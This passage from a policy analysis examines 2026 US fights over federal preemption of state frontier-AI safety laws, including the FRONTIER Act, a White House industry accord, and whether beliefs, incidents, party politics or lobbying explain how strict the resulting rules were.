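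Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the group will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around the beginning of February 2027.

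### Whether Congress will override the states

A federal law could replace the state rules before anyone learns how well they work. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have suspended many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

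Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. On 19 November, Trahan proposed turning the bill into a minimum standard that states could exceed. The new version would also require more incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

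The main argument for a single national rule is cost. The technology trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025. The few laws on frontier security are already similar, so replacing them would probably save much less.

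Overriding state laws early could leave a gap. Khan warns that Congress might cancel them years before CAISI has the methods and staff to run a federal system. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia made a similar point about the three-year suspension, saying at a debate in December, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Congress could avoid the gap by leaving each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working.

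### Beliefs, incidents, politics and lobbying

Changing beliefs about the danger explain part of the federal shift. The White House began to discuss compulsory vetting soon after Mythos showed what a model could do, and Resilient Cyber attributes the shift mostly to the new hacking abilities. But fear alone can't explain how strict the rules were, because after the summer's break-ins, which should have pushed the government further towards vetting, it chose what Trump called "self-policing".

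Incidents explain even less of what the states did. California and New York passed their laws in 2025, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law before the attack on Hugging Face became public. SB 813 came afterwards, but it imposes fewer duties on developers than any of the others.

Party loyalty is not a good explanation either. A Republican White House opposed a Republican's bill in Utah, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Control of Congress seems to matter more. Sixteen days after the election, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws survive, more likely because of her party's new majority than because of new evidence about AI.

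The influence of industry is easiest to see in what legislators removed. They dropped outside audits from the laws in California and New York, and dropped the shutdown power after SB 1047. CSIS finds that the bills that became law were mostly modest and mirrored what leading companies already did. Companies don't always get their way, as Illinois's audits show. Copying existing practice can be a sensible first step, but it limits how much a law can reduce the danger, because the most careful companies hardly have to change.

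A more charitable explanation for the federal government's restraint is that officials may think the danger is serious but believe compulsory rules would let China catch up. In the break-even test, their p and C would both be high, which could be consistent with rejecting strict rules. That would explain why they restricted foreigners' access to Mythos while leaving testing voluntary, but not why the accord omits theft of the weights, since stopping spies would help the United States keep its lead.

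New capabilities seem to best explain why the White House took up the subject again, while bargaining with companies and between politicians seems to better explain how strong the resulting rules were. A light law is therefore weak evidence that the legislators who passed it thought the danger was small. A legislator who copied SB 53 because California had studied the problem carefully would also be copying the decisions to drop its audits and cut its penalty by nine tenths.
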